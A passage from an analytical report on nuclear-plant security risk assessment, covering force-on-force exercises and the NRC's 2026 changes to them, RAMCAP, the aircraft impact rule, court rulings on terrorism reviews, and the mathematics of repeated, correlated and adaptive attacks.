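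Cautious values lower P_E, but assuming independence can raise it. Sensors may fail together if they share a power supply or if an insider switches them off. In the notional example, if the first sensor detected only attackers whom the second would have detected anyway, P_I would be 0.8 instead of 0.9. The IAEA lists other possible errors, including unnoticed equipment failures, commanders who deploy guards differently from the plan, and models that cover the day shift but not the night shift.

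Yadav and colleagues raise a different objection, about what counts as failure. The usual calculation treats the defence as beaten once the attackers destroy a target set, but the core does not overheat immediately, and operators may still save it with portable pumps and generators. The team simulated four attacks on an invented plant, all with attackers stronger than the DBT. In one, portable equipment cut the probability of core damage from 33 percent to 4 percent, and in another from 9.8 percent to 7.6 percent. So 1 − P_E can be well above the chance of a radioactive release, and the gap varies greatly between attacks.

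These numbers also affect staffing. According to Yadav and colleagues, security forces make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several plants. In one of their simulations, the plant could remove four guard posts without raising the attackers' chance of success above its original level. A plant that acted on such a result would lose guards it needed if the model was wrong.

### Force-on-force exercises

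A calculated P_E is a prediction about an attack by the specified attacker, so the most direct way to test it is to stage that attack. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team with the characteristics of the DBT tries to reach a target set and simulate its destruction, while the plant's guards try to stop it. According to Bangor Daily News (2026), the NRC has led these exercises since 1991.

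The NRC describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors first studied the site and played out attacks on a model of it. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they then wrote scenarios to probe potential weaknesses. During the exercise, one group of guards took part while another continued to protect the real plant, and electronic equipment simulated the weapons. Inspectors classed the result in one of four ways:

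- effective, if the guards carried out their protective strategy successfully;
- marginal, if they prevented the loss of a complete target set but lost part of one;
- ineffective, if they did not show that they could carry out the strategy effectively;
- indeterminate, if something in the exercise distorted the result too much to judge.

A marginal exercise would count as a success in the calculation of P_E, because the target set survives.

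An exercise tests parts of the defence that a path diagram represents poorly, such as radio calls and decisions under pressure. The NRC calls it the most realistic evaluation short of a real attack. But safety rules limit what the participants can do, and controllers have to judge the effect of weapons such as grenades. The IAEA advises care in using exercise data in models, because exercises are mainly meant to assess training or give insight into the whole system.

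One or two exercises also provide little information about the P_E of a single plant. A plant whose true P_E against the tested scenarios is 0.95 has a 90 percent chance of passing two exercises, but a plant whose true P_E is 0.63 still has a 40 percent chance. To show with 95 percent confidence that its P_E is at least 0.9, a plant would need 29 passes in a row. At two exercises every three years, that would take more than 40 years, during which the guards, the equipment and probably the DBT would all change. A failure is more informative, because it can reveal a specific weakness that the plant can fix.

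### The exercise record

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports the results of the NRC's earlier testing programme. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those tested, or 47 percent, the guards could not stop mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Edwin Lyman directs work on nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has pressed the NRC for stronger security for more than twenty years.

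If each of the 57 plants had a P_E of 0.9 against those scenarios, one would expect about six failures. The results therefore showed that the plants as a group were not that well defended, but they could not establish the P_E of any one plant.

The NRC ended the programme in 1998 and reinstated it after staff who objected went to the press. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring exercises at least every three years. Lyman writes that performance has improved significantly since the 1990s, but that about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year.

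The NRC's figures are broadly consistent with this. In 2025 it held 33 exercises at 18 sites, one of them a fuel facility. Thirty exercises were effective, one was marginal and two (6 percent) were ineffective. If the two failures happened at different sites, 11 percent of the sites had one. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. If the NRC visited about 18 sites each year, that average of one failure a year would put the rate between 5 and 6 percent of sites, near the bottom of Lyman's range.

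The fall from 47 percent is large, but it doesn't show exactly how much P_E has risen. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC increased the size of the attacking force that plants must be able to defeat, so plants tested later faced a harder test in at least that respect. Other conditions of the exercises changed too. The results are also biased in both directions, because the NRC aims its scenarios at potential weaknesses, which should lower the pass rate, and plants can prepare, which should raise it.

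Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the NRC's rating for very low security significance. An outsider who saw only the colour could easily miss that the guards had failed to demonstrate an effective defence against the DBT.

### The April 2026 decision

In February 2026, the NRC's executive director for operations proposed changes to the exercises in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Since January, the NRC had been leading one exercise at each plant every three years and observing another that the plant ran itself. The proposal would drop the observed exercise and return to two led by the NRC, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. It would also let plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and have inspectors stop rating results as effective or ineffective.

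In early April, the commissioners accepted the larger role for plants and the new treatment of results, but kept a single NRC-led exercise per inspection (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also went much further than King. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop leading exercises and will observe one that each plant conducts. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. Staff must present a transition plan by June 2028, and the agency is to adjust its oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

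Saving resources is one of the NRC's reasons. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the wider changes to security inspections keep the inspections' basic goals while using about half the resources. The agency also expects better exercises. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that plant staff know their facilities better than the NRC does and can make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target, and that without labels both sides would concentrate on learning instead of winning. King added that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort a result, so a loss in an exercise doesn't always mean the defence is poor.

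Lyman's main objection is that the plants would be testing themselves. The nuclear industry proposed a similar scheme after the NRC ended the earlier programme in 1998, and David Orrik, who had led that programme's test team, dismissed it as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman also considers the industry's request legally dubious. The law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The passage King quotes does not specify who must supply the attackers, so the dispute is partly about whether watching a plant's own exercise is enough.

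In Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report on the decision, the NRC says that moving from pass-or-fail results to a focus on training greatly reduces the concern about conflicts of interest. This is reasonable up to a point, since a plant that faces no penalty for losing has less reason to arrange a win. But the plant still has some reason not to look hard for weaknesses, because any it finds will cost money to fix.

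The change removes the tests in which an outside body wrote the scenario and supplied the attackers, though plants will still test P_E in the exercises they already run every year. It also makes the results harder to use as evidence, even before 2028, because without formal outcomes the annual count of ineffective exercises will end. That count is the main public check on whether plants as a group perform as well as their calculations predict. The NRC could drop the penalties and still publish it.

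Other changes affect which attacker the exercises represent. According to King, the industry is developing a scoring system that would limit how many features of the DBT a single scenario can include. Inspectors would also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. King expects the scenarios to remain challenging and become more realistic, but acknowledges that people may think the exercises no longer test the full DBT. That concern is reasonable, because P_E depends heavily on the attacker, so a pass against a limited attacker is weaker evidence that the plant could stop the full one. According to Lyman, a rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would also narrow the definition of sabotage.

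The value of a pass will depend largely on who chooses the attack path. In the current cycle, even when a plant chooses to write the scenario, the NRC selects the target sets, lines of attack and DBT features. Groom's assurance covers only the target. If plants choose the line of attack after 2028, the notional site's managers could stage the assault on the path with a P_E of 0.81. The site could then pass without being tested on the other path, whose P_E of 0.63 sets its score.

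## Where else is an attack assumed rather than forecast?

Besides defining the design basis threat (DBT), US agencies have assumed attacks to compare industries and to set design rules for new reactors. In court, however, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued that it need not study the consequences of an attack because nobody can determine the risk. Cryptographers also assume an attacker, and they can define it precisely enough to prove limits on what it can do.

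### RAMCAP at nuclear plants

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security wanted to compare terrorism risks across industries, from refineries to power plants. It hired an arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to develop a common method, Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) developed the nuclear version. EPRI's *Nuclear Power Plant Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* (2005) describes trials at three sites.

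The department supplied 16 benchmark attacks, covering four sizes each of aircraft strike, vehicle bomb, boat bomb and armed assault. Assessors assumed that the attackers wanted to release radiation, planned intelligently and knew everything that was public about the plant before September 2001. They also assumed no inside help, so in that respect the attackers were weaker than those in the DBT.

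For each benchmark attack, two visiting facilitators and a few of the plant's staff worked out the worst reasonable scenario at that site. They then estimated the attack's chance of success and its consequences in early deaths, early injuries and money. Each visit lasted two days, which left about 30 minutes per attack, so the estimates relied heavily on judgement. On the scale they used, any chance of success below about 3 percent counted as "beyond concern". That label is hard to defend when the stakes are high, because a 2 percent chance of success in an attack that would cost $10 billion is still an expected loss of $200 million per attempt.

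The assessors left attack frequency blank instead of setting it to 1. The department was to fill it in later, using intelligence that plant owners could not see. In the meantime, the assessors rated how attractive each scenario might look to an attacker as high, medium or low. The results were therefore conditional risks, and EPRI noted that cost-benefit decisions would still need frequencies from the department.

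The teams developed 60 scenarios at the three sites, of which 16 could have had off-site consequences. Nine of the 16 were armed assaults, six were aircraft strikes and one was a vehicle bomb. EPRI concluded that only the largest attacks could cause severe consequences, but its own count includes four armed assaults from the small and medium categories. A release of radiation would have cost billions of dollars, mainly for cleanup and for replacing the plant, and would have harmed fewer than 100 people. The method counted only early deaths and injuries, so that figure leaves out cancers that might appear years later.

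Assessors had completed 23 plants by mid-2006, according to *Development, Application, and Implementation of RAMCAP to Characterize Nuclear Power Plant Risk*, a conference paper by the developers. They later assessed every US nuclear plant. According to the 2016 National Academies committee, one insight from this work was that complying with the DBT "does not necessarily ensure negligible risk". RAMCAP included attacks that the DBT leaves out, such as aircraft strikes, so a plant could satisfy the NRC and still have a substantial conditional risk from a different or larger attack.

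Plant owners could act on the results straight away, because the trials identified procedural changes and minor fortifications that would reduce the risk from particular attacks. The department also wanted to divide resources between industries, which is harder without estimates of attack frequency because attackers may prefer refineries to reactors. EPRI judged nuclear plants to be relatively low-risk, but it compared them with the results it expected from other industries, and much of its work is for nuclear operators.

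### RAMCAP in the water sector

Later versions of RAMCAP added ways to estimate the likelihood of an attack. ASME's *All-Hazards Risk and Resilience* (2009) extended the method to natural disasters and offered three: a numerical ratio, a comparison with natural hazard risk, and an investment break-even calculation. Including natural disasters made such estimates necessary, because an analyst can't compare the yearly risk from hurricanes with a risk per attempted attack. The American Water Works Association then adapted the method for water utilities in *Risk and Resilience Management of Water and Wastewater Systems* (2010), which includes a proxy for the likelihood of terrorism in an optional appendix.

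The 2021 edition of that standard gives utilities two options, described in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024). The proxy method works through a terrorist's choice of country, metropolitan region, type of facility and particular utility. It then adjusts for the chance that the authorities stop the plot early and for how attractive each combination of target and method is. This closely resembles how Bennett, Murphey and Sherr divided up attack frequency in 1975, and it requires similar judgements. The other option is a "best estimate" based on past incidents, intelligence and knowledge of the site.

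A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risk from deliberate acts and to review the assessment every five years. Utilities may choose their own method, and EPA publishes default yearly likelihoods as a starting point. The current defaults are:

- 1 for a cyberattack;
- between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for sabotage or major theft;
- between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for a physical assault or deliberate contamination.

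EPA's default likelihood of 1 for cyberattacks is a forecast, so it would be wrong if most utilities went years without a cyberattack. In 2019 the defaults were 0.3 for business computers and 0.1 for the systems that control pumps and valves. EPA's 2021 edition raised both to 1 because reports of attacks were increasing, and it advised every utility to expect to be a target.

The low default for physical assault has drawn the most criticism. In *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, Wallace, Foster and colleagues argue that nobody has the data or intelligence to support such a number, and that intelligence about a real plot may arrive too late to act on. They also object that when a utility multiplies by a likelihood of one in a million, physical security falls to the bottom of its priorities, and the money goes to protection against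 hazards such as earthquakes instead.

An example with invented figures shows how much the default matters:

| | Cyberattack | Physical assault |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per year | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $1 million | $100 million |
| Conditional risk (per attempt) | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Unconditional risk (per year) | $10,000 | $50 |

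The assault is 5,000 times worse than the cyberattack by conditional risk, but the cyberattack is 200 times worse by unconditional risk. A utility that spends money according to either ranking relies on a view about attack frequency. The conditional ranking leaves frequency out, which treats the two kinds of attempt as equally common.

EPA's low default has more support than Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. EPA says nobody has ever reported an armed assault on a US water system, apart from active-shooter attacks, which it counts as sabotage. It cautiously assumes one physical assault somewhere in the country every one to ten years. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, so the annual chance of an assault on an average system is between 1 in 1.5 million and 1 in 150,000. If reporting is complete and there were no assaults in 20 years, the 95 percent upper limit on the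 rate would be about 1 in a million per system a year. The absence of assaults is much more informative about the rate for water systems than for nuclear plants because there are so many more water systems.

But an average may be inaccurate for a large city's reservoir. EPA recognises that systems serving major population centres may attract more attackers, and it encourages utilities to adjust the defaults. It also says the available data can't be used to determine how much any such factor should change a default. For the same reason, it gives a lone assailant and a team of 16 the same default, although it expects the lone assailant to be more common.

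Wallace and colleagues also write that there aren't enough data on attacks to prove that a utility should install door locks. This point is weaker, because locks also help prevent theft and sabotage, which EPA now rates as far more likely than an assault. One of the five co-authors is a regional sales manager at Echodyne, which sells security radar, and so has a commercial interest in greater spending on physical security.

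### The aircraft impact rule

In 2009 the NRC adopted a rule for new reactors, 10 CFR 50.150, that assumes an aircraft hits the plant. Designers must assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft used for long-distance flights in the United States, carrying a typical fuel load. The impact speed and angle must reflect how well both experienced and inexperienced pilots could control the aircraft at low altitude.

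The designer must then show that the plant would pass two tests with less reliance on action by its operators. First, the reactor core must stay cooled or the containment, the structure that holds in radiation, must stay intact. Second, the spent fuel must stay cooled or the pool that holds it must stay intact. If the design fails either test, the designer has to change it until it passes both, for example by strengthening a wall or moving backup equipment to the far side of the plant.

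The rule doesn't require an estimate of how often such a strike would occur, and it gives no credit for airport security or for the chance that the pilot misses. P_E covers everything that might defeat an attempt, but the rule counts only the building and its equipment. The result is therefore conditional on a hit, which is a stronger assumption than assuming an attempt.

NRC reviewers judge accidental crashes by their frequency, unlike deliberate strikes. Under their guidance, a site is generally acceptable if the chance of an aircraft accident causing a serious radioactive release is below about 1 in 10 million a year. Analysts can estimate this chance from flight paths and crash records. A frequency test for deliberate strikes would have required an estimate of how often people will try to fly airliners into reactors, and a designer with a low enough estimate could have left the building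 unchanged.

But the NRC still had to judge which attacks were worth assuming. It classed the strike as "beyond design basis", meaning more severe than the events a plant must withstand under the usual conservative rules. Designers may therefore use realistic calculations instead of cautious ones. The NRC presented the rule as an extra margin of safety and did not claim that reactors would be unacceptably dangerous without it. It applied the rule only to new designs, where changes are cheaper. Operating plants had to plan how to restore cooling after large fires and explosions.

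### Two courts on the consequences of an attack

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the effects of major actions that would significantly affect the environment. When the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California applied to store spent fuel in dry casks there, a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to include terrorism in its environmental review. The NRC refused, for four reasons:

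- an attack was too remote from the expected results of licensing the storage site;
- nobody could determine the risk, so the analysis would probably be meaningless;
- the Act does not require agencies to study the worst case;
- a public review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security information.

The second reason starts from the same uncertainty that leads security analysts to assume an attack and study its consequences. The NRC instead concluded that it could leave the consequences out of its review.

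In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that none of the four reasons justified a blanket refusal. It reasoned that a risk can be significant even if nobody can put a precise number on it. The NRC could still examine likely methods of attack, the site's weaknesses and the releases that might follow. The judges also found it hard to reconcile the claim that an attack was remote and speculative with the NRC's own "top to bottom" security review after 2001.

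NRC staff then did the analysis and concluded in 2007 that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem, the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. They found no significant environmental impact, and in 2011 the same court upheld the NRC's handling of the matter. The earlier ruling made the agency examine the consequences of an attack but did not change its decision to license the site.

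The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant. The court held that the Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision. It found no such connection here, because a release of radiation would also require a crime by someone else and a failure by the government agencies responsible for preventing it.

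Under this reasoning, even a risk whose frequency is well measured could fall outside the Act if the causal chain were too long. The court also held that the NRC had already done enough, partly because a general study of licence renewals had found that sabotage would cause a release no worse than a severe accident would. That finding is conditional on a successful attack, and it compares the consequences with those of accidents already studied.

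The NRC has followed the Ninth Circuit's ruling only for sites within that court's territory, so a site in California could receive an environmental analysis of terrorism that a similar site in New Jersey would not. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews, so a challenge like the one over Diablo Canyon would probably be harder to win today.

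Estimating an attack's consequences does not make the attack "reasonably foreseeable" in the legal sense, and an agency may need some view of likelihood to decide which remote events to study. But an unknown frequency is different from a low one. If an agency leaves an attack out of its analysis only because the frequency is unknown, it in effect treats that frequency as zero.

### Attackers in cryptography

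Cryptographers assume an attacker with stated powers and ask how much that attacker could achieve. In one standard definition of secure encryption, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, and the defender encrypts one, chosen at random. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. They may also ask for encryptions of other messages before guessing. Random guessing succeeds half the time, and the attacker's "advantage" measures how much better than that they can do.

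A proof of security then shows, roughly, that every attacker who uses at most t steps of computation and makes at most q requests has an advantage of no more than ε. The designer chooses t and q to be larger than any realistic attacker could manage, and picks a cipher and key length that keep ε tiny. For example, if an attacker can do no better than trying keys one at a time, 2⁸⁰ attempts at a random 128-bit key succeed with probability 2⁸⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Because t and q cover every attempt, the designer need not separately estimate how often someone tries.

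Such a proof covers methods nobody has thought of. The cryptographer usually shows how to turn any successful attack on the system into a solution to a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard, such as finding the factors of a huge number. The argument doesn't depend on how the attack works, so if the problem really is too hard to solve within that budget, no attack within the budget can succeed.

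An assessor of physical security can't make the same argument. In the cryptographic model, the attacker can only compute and make the permitted requests, so "every attacker within the budget" is an exact mathematical set. A budget of ten people and a truck doesn't define everything those people might do at a power plant, such as cutting a fence, bribing a guard or finding a drain that is missing from the plans. P_E therefore applies only to the paths and scenarios the assessor has listed.

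The cryptographic guarantee has limits too. For most practical systems, nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard, and a new algorithm could solve it. Attackers can also use information that the model leaves out. In the 1990s, researchers showed that they could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to do its calculations, which the usual definitions did not let an attacker observe. Cryptographers can add timing to the model and prove a new result, but they first have to think of timing, just as a plant's assessors have to think of the drain.

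### Assume breach

Defenders of computer networks often go further and assume that an attacker has already got in. This principle, called "assume breach", became common in the 2010s, when Microsoft and other companies promoted it. It is also part of "zero trust", an approach to network design in which users and devices don't get access just because they are inside the network.

This is like a nuclear assessment that assumes the intruders are already past the fence. The security team asks what an intruder with one employee's password could reach, and how long the team would take to notice. To find out, the organisation may give testers an ordinary account and see how far they get. It can then divide the network into separate parts, restrict what each account can do and keep backups where an intruder can't delete them.

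Network defenders assume a breach for a different reason than nuclear analysts assume an attack. Attempts to break into a large company's computers are frequent enough to count, and among thousands of staff, someone will probably open a malicious attachment eventually. "Assume breach" is therefore partly a forecast and partly a way of testing the inner defences. It provides no evidence about how well the outer defences work, so an organisation still has to test those separately.

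## When does assuming one attack overstate risk, and when does it understate it?

Assuming a single attempted attack probably overstates the yearly risk to a nuclear plant, which may go its whole working life without one, but it badly understates the yearly risk to a large company's network, which someone probably tries to break into every day.

### From one attempt to many

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, give an invented example in which a truck bomb attack on a chemical tank would cost about $13.6 million on average, not counting deaths. But they assume only one truck bombing every 25 years across a large group of sites, and most of those bombings would target something else. The tank would be attacked about once in 13,000 years, so its expected loss is roughly $1,000 a year. Reading the $13.6 million as a yearly loss would overstate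 the risk by a factor of about 13,000.

More generally, suppose that attempts arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that each succeeds with probability q, which is 1 − P_E. The expected number of successes in a year is λq. The chance of exactly n attempts is e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Multiplying these and adding up the results for every n gives e^(−λq), the chance of no success at all. Therefore

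chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−λq)

The table uses a q of 0.05 and illustrative attack frequencies:

| Expected attempts per year (λ) | Expected successes per year (λq) | Chance of at least one success | Single-attempt figure of 0.05, compared with expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 100 times too high |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 10 times too high |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 | equal |
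| 10 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 10 times too low |
| 1,000 | 50 | almost 1 | 1,000 times too low |

The bottom row is unrealistic for a power plant, but not for a computer network or for an AI model that anyone can query repeatedly.

Over T years, the expected number of successes is λTq. Assuming one attempt gives q instead, which is conservative about frequency only when the expected number of attempts, λT, is less than one. For the chance of at least one success, the break-even point is higher, at 1.03 expected attempts when q is 0.05 and 1.39 when q is 0.5, because a second success in the same period doesn't raise that chance.

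Assuming one attack can overstate the risk over a short period and understate it over a longer one. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives an example with two terrorist groups, each with a 30 percent chance a year of trying to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Each attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. The chance of an explosion is then 3.4 percent in a year and 29 percent in a decade, so the single-attempt figure of 5.6 percent is too high for one year and much too low for ten. At 0.6 attempts a year, the single-attempt figure becomes too low after about 20 months. Bunn also considered a lower rate, based only on the three to six known attempts of the previous 15 years. At that rate, the figure would become too low after two and a half to five years.

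An assessor doesn't need a precise attack frequency to apply this condition, only good reason to think that the expected number of attempts is below one. This is easy to show for a single US reactor in a single year. By the Electric Power Research Institute's reasoning, the expected number of large-scale attacks on an average reactor is less than one in 103 years. But the same reasoning implies only that the expected number for all 103 reactors together is less than one a year, which could still mean dozens over 40 years. A plant's owner could therefore call the assumption of one attempt cautious for the coming year, but a regulator responsible for every plant over several decades could not.

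*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that expert estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. At Bunn's success rate, the highest estimate implies more than 12 attempts a year. The lowest could mean that almost nobody tries or that attempts almost always fail.

The right measure also depends on whether the harm can happen more than once. A reactor can be destroyed only once, so its owner should look mainly at the chance that at least one attack succeeds. With card fraud, every success adds a loss, so the expected number of successes is more useful.

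### When one flaw lets everyone in

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance that the defence has a flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and that without the flaw every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 5 percent chance of success. But 1,000 attempts also have only a 5 percent chance of producing any success, because they all succeed or all fail.

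The expected number of successes is still 50, since there is a 5 percent chance of 1,000 successes and a 95 percent chance of none. If the attempts were independent, the number would nearly always fall between 30 and 70. For a target that attackers can destroy only once, the shared flaw is much less dangerous than independent attempts. Where losses add up, the average loss is the same, but the losses come together in a single disaster, which may be more than an insurer or a hospital can handle.

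Quick repairs help much more when the attempts depend on a shared flaw. If the defenders notice the first success and fix the flaw before the next attempt, the expected number of successes falls from 50 to 0.05. If 100 attempts succeed before the repair, the expected number falls only to 5.

Researchers who study software reliability have worked out a more general version of this example. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that has no serious fault with probability f. If it does have one, it fails each time someone uses it with probability r. Then

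chance of surviving n uses = f + (1 − f) × (1 − r)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on n, so the chance of survival never drops below f, however often people use the software. In the example above, f is 0.95 and r is 1. If the flaw worked in only one attempt in ten, r would be 0.1, and a single attempt would succeed 0.5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would still be about 5 percent, so the single-attempt figure would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

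Regulators can approve aircraft software after only about a thousand test flights, even though it may later be used on hundreds of millions of flights. Rushby and his co-authors argue that this works because regulators rely on confidence that the software has no serious fault, and at first need to predict only the next few months of a small fleet's flights. This reasoning is harder to apply to security, because attackers search for flaws and r may rise as they learn.

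The lower limit on the chance of survival also depends on there having been no failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, once the software has failed, the guaranteed chance of surviving a very large number of further uses falls towards zero, because the software can no longer be assumed to be possibly free of faults. For a security system, one successful attack would have the same effect unless the defenders found and fixed the flaw.

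A clean record can also be misleading. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a long run of tests without a failure makes it more likely that the software has no fault, but also more likely that the tests are so closely related that they all give the same result. Passing 29 independent mock assaults in a row would be strong evidence that a plant has a high P_E, but if the same team followed the same plan each time, the 29 passes might provide little more evidence than one.

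### Attackers who vary their methods or learn

Computer attacks often resemble the shared-flaw case. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that automated attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because the copies use the same technique. He then asks what would happen if each attempt were different. If a defence has n independent layers, and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is

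1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time have about a 0.1 percent chance of letting through any of five attacks. By the same formula, 17 more layers would keep the chance below 0.1 percent against five million attacks. Adding layers can therefore make up for a millionfold increase in attempts, provided the layers don't share a weakness.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts need far fewer of them. If three layers each stop 95 percent of attempts, independent attempts would get through all three once in 8,000 tries on average. In Lohn's model of learning, an attacker who has beaten a layer can always beat it again, so they would fail only about 57 times on average before getting through all three. The single-attempt figure of 1 in 8,000 would therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. But each failure may also expose the attacker.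 If the defenders detect 5 percent of attempts and respond by removing the attacker and repairing the layers, the attacker has only about a 5 percent chance of remaining undetected through 57 failures.

### A specified attacker and one who chooses to attack

So far, q has been the same for every attacker. An assessor who uses a design basis threat (DBT) keeps it the same by specifying the attacker and assuming that they try. How often real attacks succeed is a different question, because real attackers decide whether and when to try.

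Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the phrase "given that it occurs" leaves out why an attack occurs. In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will attempt B only when it will and otherwise try A. Every real attempt at B then succeeds, and the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 60 to 72 percent. A test team told to carry out plan B regardless would succeed only 60 percent of the time, so the test would understate the risk.

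An attacker's patience has a similar effect. If a site's defenses are weaker on some days, an attacker who waits for one of those days will succeed more often than one who attacks at once. This advantage may not show up in a mock assault on a date fixed in advance, or in a P_E averaged over days when every sensor works and days when one is broken. An assessor can correct for this by specifying what the attacker knows and how long they can wait.

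The people who attack may also be more capable than the average person who might. Durán and colleagues observe that attackers gather the resources they think they need, or pick targets they think they can beat. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 possible attackers would each succeed 2 percent of the time, and the other 100 would succeed 32 percent of the time. The average success rate is 5 percent. But about 18 percent of actual attempts will succeed if the more capable attackers are ten times as likely to try, and only about 2 percent will if the less capable ones are, perhaps because they are more reckless. An average over everyone who might attack could therefore be too high or too low.

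Records of past attacks can mislead in another way. Brown and Cox invented these figures for successful attacks of two types:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better for both groups. Attack A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defence against A, and if that pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

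Ezell, whose article Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that they had not shown that methods based on such toy examples would work for real terrorism risk analysis, and that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They are right on both points, though an invented table can't show how often real records are misleading. An assessor can avoid the problem in the table by specifying the attacker, because A and B are then compared for the same group.

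### Attackers stronger than the reference attacker

A result for a specified attacker covers only that attacker and weaker ones. A defence that stops ten people with explosives 95 percent of the time should do at least as well against five people with the same equipment and skills, but the 95 percent figure puts no upper limit on how often 15 people would succeed. Durán and colleagues warn that a small change in the attacker can change P_E sharply when the defence is near its breaking point, and hardly at all when it is not. Two plants with the same P_E against the DBT could therefore perform very differently against a slightly larger team.

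The total risk is the sum of λq across all kinds of attacker. Suppose attackers who match the DBT come once in 100 years and succeed 5 percent of the time, while stronger attackers come once in 500 years and succeed 90 percent of the time. Over 50 years, the expected number of attempts is 0.6, so assuming one attack overstates the frequency. But the expected number of successes is 0.025 from the first group and 0.09 from the second, or 0.115 in total. Assuming one attack by the weaker group gives 0.05, less than half of that total, because it leaves out the stronger attackers.

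Some attackers are weaker than the DBT in most respects but stronger in one. Two people with a drone or a stolen control-room password might defeat a plant that could hold off ten people with rifles. If the DBT includes neither a drone nor a password, a P_E calculated for the ten riflemen gives no upper limit on those two people's chance of success.

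## What can no longer be decided without a likelihood?

A plant's managers can't use conditional risk to work out the site's total risk or to decide how much protection is worth buying, because both depend on how often people attack and which attacks they choose. They can still use it to find the weakest path into the site and to compare ways of strengthening that path.

### Adding scenarios into a total

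In an accident study, an analyst can add up the frequencies of different scenarios. If pipe breaks cause one meltdown every 100,000 years and fires cause two, together they cause three. Doing this for every level of harm produces a risk curve, which shows how often harm will exceed any given amount. Durán and colleagues point out that analysts can't combine conditional risks into such a curve.

Suppose that a notional site faces three kinds of attack:

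| Attack | Chance of success | Harm if it succeeds (units) | Conditional risk (units per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Armed assault | 0.37 | 1,000 | 370 |
| Sabotage by an employee | 0.20 | 500 | 100 |

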